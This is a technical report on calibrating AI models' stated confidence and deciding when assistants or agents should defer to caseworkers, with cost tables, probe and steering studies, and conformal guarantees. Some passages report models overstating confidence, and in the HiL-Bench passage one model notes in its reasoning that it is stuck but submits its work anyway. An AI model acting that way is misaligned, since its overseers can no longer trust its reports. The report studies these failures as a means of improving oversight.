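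In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models in September 2026 on work closer to the benefits office's. Models from six companies answered 41 questions three times each by searching folders of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90 percent confidence in 97 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5 percent, and 94.8 percent of them were right.

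GPT-5.6-sol's gap of almost 16 points is more than two and a half standard errors, even if each question counts only once because its three runs are not independent evidence. The grading is a bigger concern. An audit found that the software had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written in another style, and that two of the 41 questions were faulty. Adding the missing formats changed 46 of the almost 1,500 answers across all models and conditions from wrong to right. If these were spread evenly, each model would gain about 3 points, and most of GPT-5.6-sol's gap would remain.

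Intervals did badly in Epstein's FermiEval test, although the models were small and are now old. The test uses estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Across GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, the 99 percent intervals contained the right answer about 65 percent of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the prompt asked for 90 percent, 59 percent when it asked for 95 and 64 percent when it asked for 99. If the office's 95 percent ranges were equally unreliable, acting on one would cost an expected 82 euros.

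Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only part of the range of possible answers each time and leaves out the extremes. If that part varied randomly, combining many intervals for the same question would recover the missing range. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results on similar problems make this doubtful, because repeated answers to one problem clustered around the same wrong value. Conformal prediction, which here used a correction fitted to questions with known answers, did restore the stated coverage.

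### How much difficulty explains

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard–easy effect to confidence that follows accuracy only loosely. Whether a model looks overconfident then depends partly on how many hard questions the test contains, as with the signal that gave foreign pensions and easier claims the same 5 percent chance of error. The open conjectures fit this pattern. They were harder than anything in these tests, and the forecasts were about 51 points above the success rate.

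The best models were underconfident on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, even though these should be the hardest of all. They usually stated 25 percent confidence but were right far more often. Some of the questions may have been partly guessable, since a kiosk is more likely to be some colours than others. The wording also makes it obvious that the model lacks the information, which the wording of a trivia question does not.

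Difficulty also can't explain why calibration differs between models on the same questions. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident on the questions where Fable 5 was nearly calibrated. On LifeEval, reasoning models averaged 53.5 percent confidence and 54.2 percent accuracy, while chat models averaged 66.5 percent confidence and 52.8 percent accuracy. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of being right was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. More reasoning also helped GPT-5 in ConfidenceBench, where its Brier score was 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the highest.

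Within one model, though, accuracy did fall more than confidence under harder conditions. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the accuracy of answers that Fable 5 gave with at least 90 percent confidence fell from 94.8 to 88.9 percent, while their average confidence fell by only one point. An office that tests its assistant on tidy files could therefore set a confidence threshold too low for real ones.

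### When most answers are above 95 percent

The table applies the office's costs to the 123 answers that each model gave in Sánchez's test when given only the relevant documents. It compares reviewing nothing, reviewing everything and reviewing only the answers with a stated confidence below 90 percent.

| Rule | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review nothing | 4,200 euros | 2,600 euros |
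| Review answers below 90% | 4,200 euros | 1,260 euros |
| Review everything | 1,230 euros | 1,230 euros |

The rule never sends a GPT-5.6-sol answer to a caseworker, so for that model it costs the same as having no rule. Fable 5's confidence is much more useful, because the 26 answers below 90 percent contain 8 of its 13 errors. But the other five errors make the rule slightly more expensive than reviewing every answer. If the grader was mistaken about just one of those five, the rule would be the cheapest option.

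A pile-up near the top limits the choice of threshold even when the stated values are in the right order. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims with 80 errors:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 98% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| 95% | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| Below 95% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

If the office takes the stated confidence at face value, it reviews the 50 claims below 95 percent and misses 65 errors, which costs 13,500 euros in total. Reviewing every claim would cost 10,000 euros. The best threshold is just below 99 percent, which sends 500 claims to caseworkers and costs 9,000 euros. The finer signal in the earlier discard test reduced the cost to 6,200 euros for the same number of claims and errors.

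The deferral rate also moves in large jumps. Raising the threshold from 98 to 99 percent increases it from 20 to 50 percent, and raising the threshold to 100 percent sends every claim to a caseworker. An office with staff for 100 reviews would take the 50 claims below 95 percent and choose another 50 from the 150 claims at 95 percent, either at random or with another signal. With the threshold at 99 percent, if an update made the model write "99" where it used to write "98", 300 claims with an 8 percent error rate would stop reaching caseworkers.

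### Extra trust in its own answers

Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared both versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured confidence by token probabilities and found that this training raised the calibration error by an average of 13 points, and that the chat format added almost 3 more.

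The researchers then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points with the true-or-false check, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

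Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average total was 198 to 315 percent when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent when they were presented as the user's, depending on how the model was asked.

A simple remedy is for the software to start a new conversation after the assistant decides a claim, present the decision as the user's, and ask how likely it is to be right. In the multiple-choice test, calibration error was on average 10, 18 or 26 points lower with this framing, depending on how the model was asked.

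Those figures probably overstate the benefit, because three of the four options in every question were wrong. Any change that lowers confidence overall looks good on such a test, but it could make an assistant that is usually right underconfident. Reframing also helped on maths problems and on questions without listed options, where average gains were 6 to 18 points. The study didn't measure whether reframing makes the assistant better at ranking wrong answers below right ones, so the office should run the discard test with both versions of the prompt.

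### Internal signals that the stated number ignores

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer will be right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained such probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model solved a problem over repeated attempts.

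A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. If the two probes relied on the same information, their weights would point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of this, is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04, so the model's internal state contained a good estimate of its accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence it stated.

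*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave 97.7 percent of its answers maximum or near-maximum confidence, and these ratings ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on the model's last layer reached 0.805.

Miao and Ungar also found that the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy peaked at 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They attribute this drop to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave one. The result is therefore better evidence for asking for the rating in a separate turn than against letting a model reason before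 it rates itself, which seems to help.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, replaced each wrong answer with the right one and traced which components responded. They focused on cases where the model was much surer of the wrong answer than of the right one. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. Many of the same components played a role across all three sets of questions, and they responded to whichever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right.

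### Steering the number

Both research teams corrected stated confidence by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, or subtracting one from it, as the model writes the number. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

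Steering seems unnecessary for deferral, because ordinary software can compare the probe's estimate with the threshold directly. Steering is more useful when a person will read the number.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same correction to every question. On factual questions about less famous subjects, it cut the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.020. A weaker correction left the error at 0.063 but had a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger correction almost certainly reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The gains were smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the best settings cut the calibration error by 33 percent for one model and 57 percent for the other.

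Probes and steering require access to a model's internal state, which an office that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Phalod tested self-verification on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with the average probability of the tokens in the chosen answer, which needs no second turn. On difficult school science questions, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. The error rate among the model's most confident answers, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept), fell from 36.4 to 14.3 percent.

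On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-7B's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and some models' scores fell. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means its check tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, trained on a reasoning model's output, fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Rewording the check moved Qwen-1.5B from slightly above its benchmark to well below it.

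The contrast between the two tests makes sense if asking a model to check its answer catches slips but not false beliefs. A model that has learned a misconception will probably confirm it when asked, just as it would repeat it in ten samples. Even where self-verification improves the ranking, a simpler signal, the total probability of the answer's tokens (not averaged over length), may do as well. It was often the stronger choice on TruthfulQA.

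### Training on a scoring rule

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence. One method gives each answer the reward

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the answer's Brier score, so accurate confidence earns the most on average.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this training lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but didn't improve how well its confidence ranked its answers. The model kept stating a few high confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

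This kind of training learns only from numbers the model happens to produce. Before training, fewer than 5 percent of the answers had a confidence below 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards any value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

push towards value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all values.

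Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of being right on a question but states 0.95 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 0.30 in the other. Counting only the Brier term, the expected reward is −0.21 for stating 0.30 and −0.63 for stating 0.95, a difference of 0.42. The push towards 0.30 is then 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.42, or about 0.0004. If the model already stated 0.30 in three of ten attempts, the push would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.42, or about 0.09, which is about 200 times as strong.

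To solve this, they fine-tune the model on a full range of confidence values before the reward training begins. For each question, they sample 50 answers and give each one a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60 percent of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each target value. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers but doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning. Across 16 tests and five reward methods, adding this stage improved calibration and ranking while accuracy stayed about the same.

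Cacioli's experiment failed for a similar reason. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it would be right, using ten sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with confidence targets close to 95 percent, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent.

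After seeing the first result, Cacioli changed the training to use all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7 percent. The new model stated either 5 or 95 percent confidence for nearly every question, and 23 percent of the answers it rated at 95 percent were wrong. Given the benefits office's costs, acting on one of those answers would lose 46 euros on average, more than four times the cost of a review.

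## Deferring in the middle of an agent's task

Suppose the office lets its assistant work as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions on its own. The assistant reads the form, looks up the rent, writes to the landlord, calculates the award and orders the payment. The office may not learn whether the result was right until the claimant appeals, long after all these steps are finished.

### Twenty steps at 98 percent

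Say a claim takes twenty steps, each step has a 98 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the award. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67.

Every step passes the office's threshold of 0.95, but one claim in three ends up wrong, at an expected loss of about 66 euros. To get 95 percent of whole claims right, the agent would need to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time.

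The steps are rarely independent, though. If the agent misreads the form on 2 percent of claims and then gets every step wrong on those claims, 98 percent of claims still come out right. If each step instead fails on a different 2 percent of claims, only 60 percent come out right. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their successes,

chance that both are right = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

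*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two steps whose success depends on the same toss of a fair coin. A stated confidence of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives a 25 percent chance that both succeed. But the real chance is 50 percent if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

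They also measured the effect on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. Multiplying one model's actual success rates over the first twenty steps gave 49 percent, but the real chance of twenty steps without an error was 62 percent. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, and on chains of four questions it made the product of the model's stated confidences far too high. In the one condition with correlated errors, overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the correlation.

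Agents can also repair some mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search, so a wrong step doesn't always make the result wrong. The office therefore needs an estimate of whether the finished claim will be right, which it can't get from confidence in the separate steps.

### Warnings that come in time

A warning is useless if it comes after a payment that the office can't recover. Suppose 100 claims will go wrong, each losing the office 200 euros. One signal flags 90 of them, but only 30 before the payment. Another flags just 50, all before the payment. Ignoring the cost of reviews, the first signal saves 6,000 euros and the second saves 10,000.

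The decision to defer should depend as much on the agent's next action as on its chance of failure. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. They recommend estimating how much stepping in now would improve the outcome, because this can differ greatly between two runs with the same chance of failure. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified almost a million agent actions and judged 0.8 percent irreversible. An office could list such actions and require a check before each one.

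*PrefixGuard* (2026) scores failure warnings on recall, the share of failures they catch, and lead, how far before the end of a run they come. Its trained monitor had an average lead of 0.15 to 0.39 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for simpler methods, whose alerts came just before the run ended. Training the monitor to look further ahead made its warnings earlier but didn't always help it catch more failures.

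An agent's stated confidence may be of little use until the end of its task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models research difficult questions online, using up to 80 searches and page visits, and state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the token-probability signals tested exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90 percent complete.

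The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87 percent of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one example, the agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 percent over four searches, then jumped to 85 percent when it opened the right man's page. The early figures reflected the agent's confidence in searches it soon abandoned.

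Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again than by intervening midway. The office could similarly let the agent finish the steps that only gather information, then check its confidence just before it orders a payment. The office would still need a separate check before the agent sends the letter to the landlord, because the agent can't take it back.

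*BAGEN* (2026), which tested models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also suggests that agents recognise failure late. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60 percent of their budget still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time. But *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that failure can be predicted from a model's internal activations before it can be predicted equally well from the model's behaviour. An office with access to those activations might get an earlier warning from them than from the agent's own statements.

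### What agents forecast about their own success

Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. They add three sources to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty: unreliable tools and surroundings, mistakes carried over from earlier steps, and mistakes passed on by other agents. An out-of-date rent register is an example of the first, and the agent can't detect it by examining its own confidence.

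In one protocol, the agent estimates at every step the chance that the whole task will succeed, and evaluators compare these forecasts with the final outcome. They report the signed gap between the two separately for early and late steps, so that underconfidence in one place can't cancel overconfidence in another. They also compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken.

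The study applied the protocol to 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and to ALFWorld tasks, with at most 50 steps each. The gaps in the table are the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
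| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were very overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. A likely reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going late will fail, and the models' forecasts don't account for this. A single correction fitted to all of Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts cut its overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but barely changed its late overconfidence.

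On the household tasks, the number of steps taken predicted outcomes much better than the forecast did. The step count's AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs and 0.768 for Llama's, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance. On the short question runs, the forecasts ranked outcomes clearly better than the step count for Gemini, with no clear difference for Qwen2.5-32B. Before paying for a more complex method, the office should test how many errors it would catch by sending caseworkers the claims on which the agent has taken unusually many steps.

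In household runs, Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake about a third of the way through, and Llama about a fifth. Both models' confidence in the mistaken action averaged about 85 percent. In six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but at most one in ten went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues blame the steps used up in undoing the mistake. The long runs used only small open-weight models, so stronger agents may recover more often.

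### Stopping as the evidence comes in

Shaikh treats the decision to hand over as an optimal stopping problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting now and waiting for more evidence. The method works like this:

1. Start with the share of similar tasks that the small model gets right, expressed as odds.
2. At each step, record a signal, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.
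3. Multiply the odds by how common that signal is in runs that end well, divided by how common it is in runs that fail.
4. Convert the odds back into a probability of success, b, and compare it with the threshold for that step.

If the model gets 90 percent of tasks right, the odds of success start at 9 to 1. A signal three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A second such signal lowers them to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The ratios come from past runs with known outcomes, so high entropy counts against the model only as much as it was associated with failure in those runs. Multiplying these ratios assumes that the signals are independent among runs with the same outcome, which is not true of real text.

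A simple version of the rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Let T be the total number of steps, t the current step, κ the cost of a step, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of an error and q the stronger model's accuracy. The agent should hand over if

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first two terms are the threshold for a single decision, and the last is the saving from skipping the remaining steps.

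This version leaves out the option of taking one more step and deciding then. The optimal rule includes it by working backwards from the final step, where the lowest possible loss is the smaller of the losses from handing over and from answering. At each earlier step, the rule compares the loss from handing over with the loss from taking one more step plus the lowest possible loss after it, averaged over the signals that might appear. Shaikh proves that this always produces a threshold for each step.

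In a simulation with 40 steps, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing over to a human and 0.002 for each step. The last column adds the cost of errors to the published computing costs.

| Rule | Right answers | Handed over | Total cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0% | 0.479 |
| Stronger model for every task | 90.1% | 100% | 0.249 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.195 |
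| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.151 |

The simple rule starts with a threshold of 0.83, far above the small model's average success rate, and hands over 62 percent of tasks after a single signal. The optimal rule keeps its threshold below 0.1 until the last step, then raises it to 0.75, because another step uses few resources and brings more evidence. Both rules are more accurate than the stronger model only because the simulation assumes the stronger model is right 90 percent of the time, however hard the task is.

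Miscalibration can eliminate the gain. In another test, Shaikh gave 30 percent of the failing runs the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47 to 37 percent, even though the small model needed more help. At the simulation's prices, the total cost would be at least 0.249 per task, so sending everything to the stronger model would cost no more.

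Shaikh also tried a version with one fixed threshold on 257 programming problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model solved 62.3 percent alone. Handing 37 percent of the problems to the larger model, on average 29 percent of the way through the answer, raised this to 74.7 percent without increasing the number of tokens generated. However, token counts understate the compute the method needs, because the larger model uses more compute per token. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so stopping early meant relying on a weaker estimate. The optimal stopping rule has not been tested on real models.

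### When a person takes over

Shaikh built the method for handing over to a stronger model, and handing over to a person instead would change several of its terms. If each step costs 2 cents, twenty remaining steps raise the office's threshold by only 0.002, so saving steps is a weak reason to interrupt a caseworker. The main reason to stop early is that the agent may be about to do something irreversible. Shaikh's model omits this risk because it counts only errors in the final answer.

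The burden of handing over also varies. A caseworker who takes over a claim at step 15 has fifteen steps to read and may accept a mistake made in one of them. The claim may also have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention, so the best choice for one depends on what the others need. When an agent can do no more work without a missing fact, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether the agent should search again or ask. An agent with more work that doesn't depend on the answer may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

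People may also prefer predictable interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Asking a question or handing over the claim

In Shaikh's method, the small model never gets the task back. By contrast, an agent that asks for clarification gets a missing fact and still makes the decision itself. For the household whose form has no question about the adult son, one message to the claimant might be enough. For the foreign pension, the claimant probably can't explain how the office's rules apply, so a caseworker should take over.

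Suppose a message costs 2 euros and caseworkers make no mistakes. If the answer about the son raises the chance of a right decision from 50 to 98 percent, asking has an expected cost of 2 + 0.02 × 200 = 6 euros, compared with 10 for a review. If the agent has a 70 percent chance of getting the pension right and the claimant's answer doesn't change that, asking has an expected cost of 2 + 0.30 × 200 = 62 euros. A single uncertainty score isn't enough to identify which claim needs a caseworker more, because the pension claim does even though its initial risk of error is lower. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

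### How often agents ask, and when

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask at the right moments. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. Most of these gaps became apparent only once the agent started work. A language model played the human and supplied a fact only when a question was about one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each:

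| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, the success rate fell from 67–85 percent to 1–9 percent. The test is deliberately harsh, since a model fails the task if it misses a single gap, and the researchers excluded tasks that a model could solve by guessing. All four models have newer successors. But the results show two faults. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing, while Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Better uncertainty estimates might help with the first fault, but fixing the second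 requires a rule that makes the agent stop.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated questions. After training, the model found more of the gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

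Evidence from everyday use is less clear. Anthropic analysed 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

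For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, which they note is much less often than Anthropic reported. Users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half of all turns. Some of those objections probably concerned things the agent should have asked about, but others came from ordinary bugs or users changing their minds, which no question would have prevented.

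## Setting the threshold and auditing it in use

Whether the benefits office relies on disagreement, stated confidence or an agent's forecast, it needs claims with known answers to turn the signal into a threshold. Suppose senior caseworkers have checked 3,000 recent claims, picked at random from everything the assistant decides. The office divides them into three sets of 1,000 and works in this order:

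1. Use the first set to fit a correction that turns the raw signal into a realistic chance of error.
2. Apply the correction to the second set and choose the threshold there.
3. Keep both fixed and measure the error rate among the accepted claims in the third set.

The office can't use one set of claims for everything, because a correction or threshold usually performs better on the claims used to fit it than on new ones. If the final check fails and the office adjusts the threshold until it passes, the office has used the third set for fitting and needs new claims for another check.

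### Correcting the signal's scale

The simplest correction for probabilities is temperature scaling. If zᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to option i, the corrected probability is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is called the temperature, like the setting that controls random sampling, but here it changes only the reported probabilities, not the answers. Developers choose the T that gives the correct answers in the first set the highest overall probability. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two options and T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the original odds. A confidence of 98 percent, or odds of 49 to 1, becomes odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5 percent, and the claim goes to a caseworker.

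Temperature scaling needs few checked cases because it fits only one number, the temperature T, but a single T can't fix every fault. GPT-5-mini was underconfident about some loans and overconfident about some comments, so any single T would make one of those problems worse. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) fitted a separate T for each of two questions that a sales assistant answers about a price quote. Calibration error fell from 0.032 to 0.016 on whether to involve a manager, but rose from 0.016 to 0.018 on whether to commit to the quote, where there was little to correct.

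Isotonic regression merges groups as Dimitriadis and colleagues do for reliability diagrams, then sets each answer's corrected confidence to the share of right answers in its group. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than temperature scaling. It also gives every answer in a group the same confidence, so the office has to break ties with the raw signal.

For an ensemble, the office can widen the spread by multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by the same factor. If the spread–error ratio is 0.5, the factor is 2, and predictions of 480, 500 and 520 euros become 460, 500 and 540. The office should remove any bias first, or the wider spread will hide it.

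One factor isn't enough if overconfidence grows with the size of the case, as it did for river flows. In the earlier example with a spread of 5 euros, 5 percent of small awards and 32 percent of large ones were off by more than 20 euros. If small and large awards are equally common, the best single factor is about 3.2, which implies that 21 percent of each would be off by more than 20 euros, so the office would need a separate factor for each size.

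### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction corrects a range by an amount taken from checked cases. Suppose the assistant gives a 95 percent range for each award, and the office has 199 checked claims for the correction. Epstein and colleagues used these steps on language models' ranges:

1. For each checked claim, calculate how far the correct answer lies outside the range, as a negative number if it lies inside.
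2. Sort the 199 distances and take the 190th smallest, because 190 is 95 percent of 199 + 1.
3. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

If the 190th distance is 35 euros, a range of 480 to 520 euros becomes 445 to 555. As with the rank histogram, if a new claim is exchangeable with the 199 checked ones, its distance is equally likely to have any of 200 ranks. The corrected range contains the right award if the distance has one of the lowest 190 ranks. The correction works however poor the original ranges are, although poor ranges need more widening.

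The guarantee is an average over all claims and over all the sets of 199 claims that the office might have drawn. With any one set, the real coverage is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. Coverage can also differ greatly between types of claim. If the ranges contain the right award for 97 percent of ordinary claims and 77 percent of foreign pensions, and foreign pensions make up a tenth of the total, overall coverage is still 95 percent. The office could fit a separate correction for foreign pensions, but only if it has checked enough of them.

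The accepted claims are a subgroup too, so a guarantee for all claims doesn't apply to them. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested conformal prediction on two language models that choose from a list of options. The method produced a set of options meant to include the right one 90 percent of the time, and the system accepted an answer only if the set contained a single option. On data that differed from the calibration data, an average of 24.5 percent of the smaller model's accepted answers and 12.1 percent of the larger model's were wrong. The difference in the data explains some of these errors, but the method doesn't limit errors among accepted answers even without that difference.

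### Certifying the accepted claims

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed ranges to other kinds of loss. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the method's standard theorem covers only losses that either only rise or only fall as the threshold increases. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the error rate among accepted claims, because accepting one more claim lowers the rate if the claim is right and raises it if the claim is wrong.

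Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target on the checked claims is therefore risky, since the error rate may have dipped there by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which such a rule exceeds its target error rate even though the checked and new cases come from the same distribution. Liu and Du chose the loosest threshold that met a 10 percent target, and 10.6 percent of the automatically settled decisions were wrong. An excess that small could be chance, but the rule left no safety margin.

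Wang and colleagues instead certify a stricter threshold on separate data, then loosen it only as far as its safety margin allows. Suppose the target error rate is 5 percent, and the strict threshold is known to accept 60 percent of claims with an error rate of 2 percent. With 1,000 more checked claims, one version of the method could accept at most 18 that the strict threshold would reject, because it allows for every added claim being wrong. The office would gain less than two percentage points of coverage.

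The final check can be simpler if the threshold is already fixed. Suppose the office wants to promise that at most 1 percent of accepted claims are wrong. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in n accepted claims would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. The office can therefore make this promise with 95 percent confidence if it checks 299 accepted claims and finds no errors. To allow for one error, it needs a sample of 473, and to allow for two, 628. It should choose the sample size in advance, because checking more claims each time an error turns up would weaken the guarantee. At a deferral rate of 15 percent, it needs to draw about 352 claims to get 299 accepted ones.

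Even a good assistant can fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the promised limit, it has a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 299 claims and a 39 percent chance of making no more than two in 628. Saeed and colleagues had this problem with a 5 percent target. They had only 60 to 350 accepted calibration cases, so a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2 to 3 percent. When they certified thresholds on ordinary data alone, in most runs none passed, so the system deferred everything.

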